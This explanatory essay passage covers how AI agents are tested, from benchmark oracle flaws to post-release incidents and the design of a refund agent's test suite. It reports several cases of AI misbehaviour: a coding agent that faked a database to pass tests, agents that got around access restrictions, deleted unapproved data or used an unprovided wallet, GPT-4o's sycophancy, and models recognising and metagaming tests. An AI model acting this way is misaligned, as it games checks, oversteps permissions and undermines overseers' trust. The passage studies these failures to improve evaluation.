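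More tests can reveal wrong answers, but they may still miss much of what people want from code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this in 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real Python project. A fix counts as working if it passes tests from the project. METR asked maintainers of some of those projects to review fixes written by AI agents.

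METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests, after adjusting for the original human-written fixes that maintainers also turned down. Some of the agents' rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the main problem. The estimate doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they couldn't revise their fixes in response to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would.

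For the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that refunds the right customer but insults her first. It would pass a test that only compares the final database with the expected one.

### Failing tests with good code

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to make the original SWE-bench more reliable. In 2024, reviewers removed tasks whose descriptions were too vague or whose tests rejected valid solutions. The new version still rejected some correct fixes and accepted some incorrect ones. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis in which 7.8% of the fixes that the benchmark counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

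In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests were too narrow. One task's tests used a function called get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests were too broad and checked for features that weren't in the description.

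The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so the share across all 500 is at least 16%.

The shop could make both mistakes by requiring one exact reply and by failing the agent for not sending a confirmation email that nobody had told it to send.

Passing bad work and failing good work can cancel out in the average score. Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's work is good, the tests wrongly pass a share $a$ of the bad work, and they wrongly fail a share $b$ of the good work. The agent's score is

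$$\text{score}=p(1-b)+(1-p)a.$$

If the agent handles 60 of 100 conversations well, but the tests wrongly fail 12 of those and pass 12 of the 40 bad ones, the score is 60%. That matches the agent's true success rate, even though 12 of the 60 passes and 12 of the 40 failures are wrong. A developer who used the individual results to decide what to fix would waste time on conversations that went well and miss some that didn't.

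The same errors make improvement look smaller than it is. Here $a$ is 30% and $b$ is 20%, so if the agent improved until it handled 80 conversations well, its score would rise only to 70%. In general, the measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by $1-a-b$, which here is one half.

A perfect agent would score only 80%, because the tests would reject a fifth of its correct solutions. An agent could score higher only by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the answers. OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage when a test accepts only that fix. A very high score on a benchmark with faulty tests can therefore be a reason for suspicion.

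Adding more tests of the same kind would let fewer bad fixes pass, but it could also reject more good ones. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding-agent company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them, meaning accept them into the project. This is much closer to what developers care about. But it doesn't remove the oracle problem, because maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, and METR's maintainers rejected some changes that their own projects had once accepted.

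### The data store that didn't store the data

An AI system that can see its test results may find a way to pass without doing the job. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes an example that Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at a 2026 conference. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test, but it had stopped storing the data.

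*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, gives the original account. It describes Jitskit, a system in which coding agents write a database from scratch, test it and keep revising it to make it faster. The databases were key-value stores, which save a value under a key and return it on request. A refund agent might use one to save each customer's address under a customer number.

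After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported the sixfold gain. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to read saved values. The test program had generated each value by applying a formula to its key and a small starting number called a seed. The agent had worked this out, so its database saved only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test read it.

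The database always returned the right answers, so it passed the correctness tests. It was faster because the seeds took up much less space than the full values. In the paper's usual set-up of 250 million 100-byte values, the full values would fill 25 gigabytes, while the seeds would need only 4 gigabytes and could fit in memory. The database would have been useless to a shop, because real data such as customers' addresses can't be generated from a formula.

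Krentsel and colleagues use this case to distinguish three ways in which a program can pass its tests and still fail:

- *The requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. According to the researchers, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply.
- *The model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a description of the world, not a language model.) The test values were predictable, and real ones needn't be.
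- *The evaluation gap* is the difference between the written requirements and what the tests check, even under the assumed conditions. A suite that never tries a 45-day-old kettle has this gap if the 30-day rule is in the agent's instructions.

Coverage measures mostly address the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues say that a mathematical proof can close this gap completely if the requirements and conditions are fixed, but that nobody can generally prove the other two gaps closed in a changing world. Adding AI reviewers doesn't solve this problem if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

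The data store may not have had a requirement gap, though. An example specification in Liu and colleagues' paper requires a read to return the last value written. If that rule applied during the run, the requirement was already there, and the problem was that the test values were too predictable to check it. Adding "store whatever the user supplies" to the specification wouldn't have made any test fail, but using unpredictable values would have exposed the trick.

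Liu and colleagues recommend giving the test values a random element that the program can't access. They also suggest restarting the database during the test and limiting its memory, to check that it actually saved something.

Unpredictable values wouldn't have stopped a shortcut in another run, where the keys in the test data were whole numbers with few gaps. The agent used each number directly as a location in memory, which was fast but would have failed with ordinary keys such as names. Jitskit has a separate auditor agent that looks for such shortcuts and writes new tests to block them. In a run on the same data, the auditor caught this shortcut by scrambling the keys, and fixing it made the database 17% slower.

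Other faults survived because the performance test lasted only 30 seconds. None of the databases ran out of room in that time, so none reclaimed space from old data. Some would have shut down after reaching a fixed limit, and one could silently lose new data in a situation described in a code comment as extremely rare. Liu and colleagues suggest longer and more varied tests, but think some of these faults may need stronger methods, such as formal verification.

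A similar problem can arise even when the agent isn't looking for shortcuts. Suppose every valid refund in the shop's test suite is for $40. An agent that always refunds $40 would pass, whatever the customer had paid. If the shop spends months adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 50 conversations, the instructions may work better for those conversations than for real customers. Krentsel and colleagues advise running the final evaluation on inputs that nobody used during development.

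## Failures found after release

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The update had done well on most of OpenAI's tests.

### An update that users liked

In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described what it had checked before the release:

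- *Offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results "generally looked good".
- *Safety evaluations* looked mainly for harm done by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- *A trial with a small number of users* (an A/B test, which compares two versions) suggested that they liked the new model.
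- *Expert testers* spent time talking to it. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, discourages sycophancy. Checking the Model Spec for rules without tests could have revealed this gap in requirement coverage.

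The user trial failed for a different reason. Its inputs were as realistic as possible because they came from real users, but its oracle was those users' preferences, and people often like being flattered. A trial ten times as large would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so the trial partly measured something the model had learned to maximise.

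OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, may have caused the problem together. Weyuker's anticomposition axiom describes this risk, though OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the parts.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the user trial went well. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try updates early.

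Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out to be harmless, so this failure alone doesn't show that the company should have listened to them. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* raises the question of what the missing test would have shown if OpenAI had run it. A sycophancy score would have helped only if OpenAI had also decided how much flattery was too much.

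### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A test with one message and one reply can't reveal a fault that appears only after a hundred messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke its safety rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", but didn't say how long the conversations in its earlier tests had been.

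In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation because very long chats could confuse the model. The limit left fewer situations to test, but it also prevented long conversations that people may have found useful.

Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a 1% chance of breaking a rule, a conversation with 10 replies would have about a 10% chance of containing a violation, and one with 100 replies would have about a 63% chance. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which the chance per reply rises as the conversation gets longer. To tell which is happening, a tester could send the same message at the start of a new chat and at the end of a long one, and repeat both many times. The refund shop could do this with a request for a refund on a neighbour's order.

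By October 2025, OpenAI had built a set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations, to test its models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary long chats go wrong. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

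Random sampling would be a poor way to test how models respond to suicidal users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people in every million, but a random sample of 1,000 users would contain only one or two. Clinical judgment is also an imperfect test oracle, since the clinicians who rated the models' answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

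OpenAI was still working on this the following spring, when it announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

### Robotaxis and school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 driverless taxis because some had driven past stopped school buses while the lights were flashing or the stop arm was out. This happened even though the taxis had covered millions of miles and have a much narrower job than a chatbot, driving only in places the company has chosen.

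Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

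The old feature had not caused this problem before Waymo introduced the new prediction method. Waymo didn't describe its pre-release tests in the filing, so it is unclear whether they included school buses, though they may well have. The car could pass tests with many stopped buses if its software never determined that the car was in the way.

Waymo released the software widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in these cases and found the cause. They released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

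Waymo's overall safety record couldn't have revealed that its cars were illegally passing school buses. Its chief safety officer said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that is right, an injury count leaves out dangerous actions that haven't yet injured anyone.

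The fix didn't end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus incidents, including five after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet, because the rollout took until 17 November.

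That can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The NTSB's investigation was still open in March 2026.

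Testing the driving software on the assumption that humans answer correctly would miss this fault. The shop has the same problem if its agent refers doubtful refunds to an employee, because the employee is part of the system too.

Waymo has since issued recalls for other situations that its cars handled badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) cover flooded lanes on faster roads and construction zones on freeways.

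### Agents that kept going

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It soon behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. It got around restrictions on outside access and also published the results on GitHub, apparently to follow the instructions for the benchmark it was working on.

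OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction. The new model spent an hour looking for a way past it. If an earlier model passed a test by giving up, that result would be weak evidence about a more persistent model. The new model might also have passed a test that lasted only ten minutes.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The replays were not exact, because the model could act differently the second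 time. OpenAI then restored limited access. It had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI tested for something close to the fault that users later reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. The largest version, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a score that also required finishing the task. The card also warned that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, though the rates were low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one of the card's examples, in which a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted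 three others without asking.

A week after the card came out, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the user had given the agent full access to the computer without the usual protections. The agent then tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting for the home folder's location, and deleted the home folder by mistake.

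A test of overwriting within a task can miss this combination of conditions. The low average rate in the card also gives little idea of how much damage one mistake could do. For a shop, the equivalent would be testing the refund agent with a $100 payment limit and then removing the limit for real customers.

### What incident reports leave out

Incidents are good evidence that a particular situation needs a test, but poor evidence about how well testing works overall, because the faults that tests catch before release rarely become public. Suppose one company's tests catch 95 of 100 serious faults and another's catch none of five. Both companies release products with five serious faults, and their public records look the same.

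The record also depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. A company with no published cases might have safer agents, or it might not have looked.

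US carmakers have to report safety defects to the regulator, but AI companies have no common standard for reporting incidents like these. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the voluntary system that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources and had 44 at one count. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total isn't a failure rate, and a rise could just mean that people are searching harder.

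Testers couldn't have tried every possible combination of circumstances before the Waymo recall, and "a stopped school bus that the car thinks it is blocking" was one of a huge number. It seems an obvious situation to test only in hindsight.

Sometimes a test revealed the fault but nobody noticed. Forlini describes a test on 26 June 2026 in which a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September, about two months after it released GPT-5.6. In another case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of its responses as correct. More coverage wouldn't have helped in either case, because the test runs had already produced the faulty behavior.

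### Replaying real conversations

If testers can't think of every situation, they can take situations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to do this at OpenAI in 2026:

1. Pick random points in recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including the user's latest message.
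2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, using another model.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed set of grading instructions. This gives a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The sample automatically matches the operational profile, at least for the period it comes from. For the shop, a replay would include the two-word message "kettle broken" as often as customers send it.

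Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results, but they had updated the method after the model's release. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused failures.

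In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

The replays did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging because those changes matter most, but a team can't know before release which categories will change.

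The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This was the only new fault of this kind in the period, so it is weak evidence of how many others a search would find.

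Replays have three limits that matter for the shop. Very rare failures may not appear, since a million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The method also generates only the next reply, so it can't show how a customer would respond to the new agent. In a refund conversation, it might stop at "Shall I go ahead?", before the agent issues the refund. Finally, a realistic sample doesn't improve the oracle. OpenAI could have replayed a million conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o and still missed the problem if nobody had told the grader to look for flattery.

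Developers can look for faults nobody has listed by starting with unhappy users. In January 2026, OpenAI described using models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then checking whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. This could help the shop find customers whom its agent had misled. It would probably be worse at finding flattery, which tends to please people.

Agent runs are harder to replay because agents' tools change things. Running an unreleased refund agent on a shop's live database could send real money to the wrong people. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. GPT-5.4 then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked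 these resources. Guessing would give 50%. The runs came from OpenAI employees' coding work, and a realistic simulation doesn't by itself show that forecasts of agents' failures will be accurate.

A company with no conversations of its own could start with public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, to forecast AI misbehaviour in real use. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and one in 20 was wrong by a factor of more than about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest. Public chats may help the shop test how its agent talks, but they are a poor guide to how it will use the refund tool.

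OpenAI has begun to publish these forecasts. The GPT-5.6 card predicted that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed mental health responses, with both rates staying below one in 1,000. Such forecasts are useful because people can check them later, but OpenAI had changed the method too much to fairly check the ones it made for GPT-5.5.

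### Releasing to a few people first

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a replay, it shows how people respond to the new system and what the system's actions do in the real world, but it also exposes those users to any faults.

Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month and gives 1% of them, or 1,000, to a new version of its agent. A fault that affects one conversation in 500 has an 86% chance of occurring at least once that month. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only about 10%. The shop also has to notice the fault, and a customer who was paid by mistake may not complain.

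OpenAI's two experiences show that the problems a company finds depend on what it monitors. In the small trial of GPT-4o, OpenAI measured whether people liked the model and released it based on the result. Staff watched what the long-running agent did, and OpenAI stopped before giving it to more people. A trial can also miss situations that arise only at certain times of year. A robotaxi tested during the summer holidays would encounter few school buses, and a refund agent tested in November wouldn't deal with customers returning Christmas presents in January.

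### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is getting harder to defend because models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also checked the reasoning that the copy in the conversation wrote before answering, looking for statements that it was taking an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

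| Type of conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

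The first column shows that the model could recognise a test when asked, but not that it had thought about being tested while doing the task. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The other two columns are more worrying because they show the model bringing up the subject itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

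Models seem to be increasingly aware of being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its own results much less informative. OpenAI also listed this awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for Astra.

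This weakens any coverage figure, because whether a conversation looks like a test may affect the agent's behaviour, just as the age of the order or the customer's manner may. If every conversation in a suite looks like a test, the suite covers only one value of that condition. The shop could test all 1,024 combinations in its table of five factors and still have no evidence about how its agent behaves in conversations that look real. More runs wouldn't help, because they would look like tests too.

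Nobody seems to have measured how often customer-service agents recognise a simulated customer, but the length, politeness and detail of the simulated customer's messages are likely clues. Judging by the table, replaying real messages removes many of these clues. But the shop's records may not include an attempt to steal a refund with a forged approval. The shop would then have to invent that conversation, which would be easier to recognise as a test.

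## Designing a test suite for an AI agent

Official documents cover how to organise testing in more detail than how much testing is enough, so a company will have to choose most of the numbers itself.

### What standards and the law ask for

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have published two documents on testing AI. One is *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), also known as TR 29119-11, a technical report that offers guidance and sets no requirements. It describes the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI and introduces ways to test the inside of a neural network. ISO has closed its latest review of the report and still lists the 2020 edition.

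ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2, 2025) sets requirements, but only for companies that choose to follow it. They must use the testing process and documentation set out in two older software standards. They list the risks, rate each by its likelihood and consequences, and choose tests to match. Coverage measures are among the options for dealing with a risk. Under this approach, the right amount of coverage depends on the risk, so the shop would still have to decide how thoroughly to test for payments to strangers.

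In the United States, NIST's guidance on automated evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, still seems to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

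NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document on automated benchmark evaluations, is only partly relevant to an organisation testing its own agent because it excludes red teaming and agent evaluations. A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what such an organisation needs. Like NAAIMES, it describes a process, in this case a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own aims.

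The EU's AI Act is the only one of these documents with legal force. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds, and the article doesn't specify a coverage measure. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys. A refund agent probably belongs to neither group, but setting thresholds before seeing the results is a good idea for any company.

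### Turning three rules into twelve specifications

The shop should first decide what its rules mean, including when the 30 days begin. Suppose it counts from the day of purchase, because every order record includes that date. It can then write four specifications for each rule, one where the agent should pay and three where it shouldn't.

| Rule | The agent should refund | The agent should not refund |
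|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer's own order | A stranger's order; a spouse's order; an order with no owner on record |
| Under 30 days | An item 29 days old | An item exactly 30 days old; a 45-day-old item that the customer says came "a few weeks ago"; an item with no date on record |
| Confirmation | The customer agrees after hearing the amount | The customer only asks the amount; says "go ahead" before hearing it and never repeats it; agrees and then changes their mind |

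Everything else in each test stays normal. In the test with the spouse's order, for example, the item is 12 days old and the customer agrees to the amount, so the agent's only good reason to refuse is that the order belongs to the spouse.

Each specification needs testing with more than one kind of customer, so the suite uses three of the manners from the pairwise table: cooperative, vague and insistent. It omits the fourth, asking the amount without agreeing, because that is already a specification. This makes 36 combinations of specification and customer.

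The 16 pairwise situations test combinations of conditions, but only one of them, the cracked-kettle conversation, should end in a refund. Every pair of values appears exactly once, so a 12-day-old item and its rightful owner occur together only in that test. An agent that refused every refund would therefore pass 15 of the 16 situations. This is partly why the shop needs the twelve specifications, three of which require a payment.

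Writing down the outcomes also shows that the shop has no rule on whether a customer can get a refund for an order that hasn't arrived. The pairwise suite includes four undelivered orders, but three belong to someone else or have an unclear owner, and in the fourth the order tool never responds. The shop should decide on a rule and add a test in which the tool works and the undelivered order belongs to the customer.

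### Building the situations

Each run needs a fresh copy of the test database, so that a refund in one conversation can't affect the next. Dates also need care, because a test order that is 29 days old today will be 30 days old tomorrow, and the right outcome will change from a refund to a refusal. The test program should either set the purchase date just before each run or freeze the clock. Freezing the clock also prevents a conversation that starts just before midnight from crossing the limit halfway through.

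The tests should use a copy of the payment system that records refunds without moving money. A small program between the agent and the order tool can simulate the errors, missing responses and incomplete records that the pairwise tests need. Before each conversation, code should check that the order exists, has the intended owner and age, and has not already had a refund unless the test calls for one.

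After each run, a person or program has to check that the simulated customer did its part. If a customer who was supposed to withdraw never does, the run hasn't tested withdrawal, and the shop should replace that run. The checker shouldn't be given the agent's result, because that could lead to finding fault with the customer only when the agent failed.

### An oracle for each rule

No single oracle suits all three rules, because the evidence for each is in a different place.

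| What to check | Evidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer's login and the owner in the order record | Code compares them at every refund call |
| Under 30 days | The purchase date and the time of the refund call | Code counts the days |
| Confirmation | The messages before the refund call | A model judges whether the customer agreed to the stated amount, and a person reviews the judgement |
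| Right amount | The price paid and the payment record | Code compares them |
| Honest report | The agent's final message and the payment record | A model judges whether they agree |

The last two rows come from outside the shop's written rules. When the Princeton University researchers used a language model to check τ-bench traces against a list of constraints, incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation for every AI model they tested. The shop's rules cover who can get a refund and when, but they don't require the amount to be correct, so an agent that refunded $400 for a $40 kettle would break none of them.

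For the nine specifications where the agent shouldn't pay, the oracle should check for refund calls as well as completed refunds, because a forbidden call is a mistake even if the tool blocks it. For the three where the agent should pay, the oracle should check that there is exactly one refund, for the right amount and against the right order.

The confirmation check is the least reliable because it depends on judging language. "OK" might mean "yes, refund me" or "I see". A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good conversations would produce about six false alarms in a sample of 300. Missed violations are worse than false alarms because nobody looks for them. Code can extract the few messages before each refund call, so a person can read them all. At a generous three minutes each, 300 conversations would take 15 hours.

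Before testing the agent, the shop should try its oracles on a few traces with known answers, such as one where the agent issues a refund one message before the customer agrees. The shop can reuse these traces to check the judge whenever somebody changes its instructions or the model behind it.

### Choosing the number of runs

The plan has four groups of tests and 740 runs.

| Group | Make-up | Runs |
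|---|---|---|
| Combined conditions | 16 pairwise situations × 10 runs | 160 |
| Rules | 12 specifications × 3 kinds of customer × 5 runs | 180 |
| Attacks | 5 goals × 2 channels × 10 attempts | 100 |
| Expected use | 300 different conversations, once each | 300 |

The repeats in the first two groups help catch faults that don't appear every time. If the agent breaks a rule in 20% of runs of one pairwise situation, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing it. Five runs would have only a 67% chance, but each specification gets 15 runs across the three kinds of customer, which raises the chance to 96% if the customer's manner doesn't affect how often the fault appears.

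Rarer faults are much harder to catch. Ten runs have a 40% chance of revealing a fault that appears 5% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. If the shop can do extra runs, it should probably use them on the ownership specifications, where a mistake does the most harm.

The five attack goals could be a refund on a stranger's order, a refund on an item that is too old, a second refund on the same order, a refund larger than the price, and another customer's personal details. An attacker could pursue each through the chat window or a note attached to an order. The attacker should change its approach after each failed attempt.

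For the last group, the shop needs a random sample of the conversations it expects. Its records of customers writing to human employees are a good source. A simulated customer can start with the real opening message and then write new replies based on the facts in the old conversation, because the real customer's later replies were responding to the employee rather than the agent.

Only this last group can be used to estimate how often the agent will fail. If all 300 conversations are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Even if all 740 runs are clean, it would be wrong to claim a bound of 0.4%, because the shop chose the other 440 for being awkward, repetitive or hostile, and they don't reflect how often such conversations happen.

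Even the 1% figure assumes that future conversations will resemble the old ones and that simulated customers behave like real ones. Once the agent is in use, the shop can avoid relying on simulated customers by grading a random sample of 300 real conversations. It could repeat this every few months to check whether new conversations still resemble the old ones.

### Deciding when to stop

The shop should write its stopping rule before the first run. A reasonable one would allow release only if:

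- every planned combination has had its full number of valid runs;
- none of the 740 runs contains a forbidden refund call or discloses another customer's details;
- the 300 expected conversations contain no more than three lesser failures, such as refusing a valid refund.

With three lesser failures in 300, the upper bound on their rate is 2.6%. A fourth would take it to about 3%.

Whether these limits are strict enough depends on what happens after a mistake. At 100,000 conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 bad conversations, and 300 clean runs can't rule out a rate just below 1%. The Princeton University researchers suggest judging results by whether a person remains involved, since 90% accuracy may be adequate for an assistant whose work somebody checks but inadequate for an agent acting alone. If the shop can't accept the remaining risk, it could run about 3,000 sampled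 conversations instead of 300. It would often be cheaper to have the refund tool check ownership and dates in code, or to have an employee approve large payments.

A stopping rule can also fail if the shop keeps testing new samples until it gets the result it wants. Suppose the agent makes a forbidden refund call in 1% of conversations, and the shop's changes to its instructions make no difference. A sample of 300 conversations will be clean 5% of the time, but if the shop draws a new sample after each change, it has a 39% chance of at least one clean result in ten tries. The final report should therefore give the number of earlier attempts, and readers should be suspicious of a clean result that follows nine bad ones with no convincing fix.

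For a single situation, the shop can save runs by using a method designed for repeated looks at the data. Bhardwaj adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop is happy if the agent grants valid refunds to vague customers 95% of the time and unhappy if it does so 85% of the time. After $f$ failures and $s$ successes, it calculates

$$f\ln\frac{0.15}{0.05}+s\ln\frac{0.85}{0.95}\approx 1.10f-0.111s.$$

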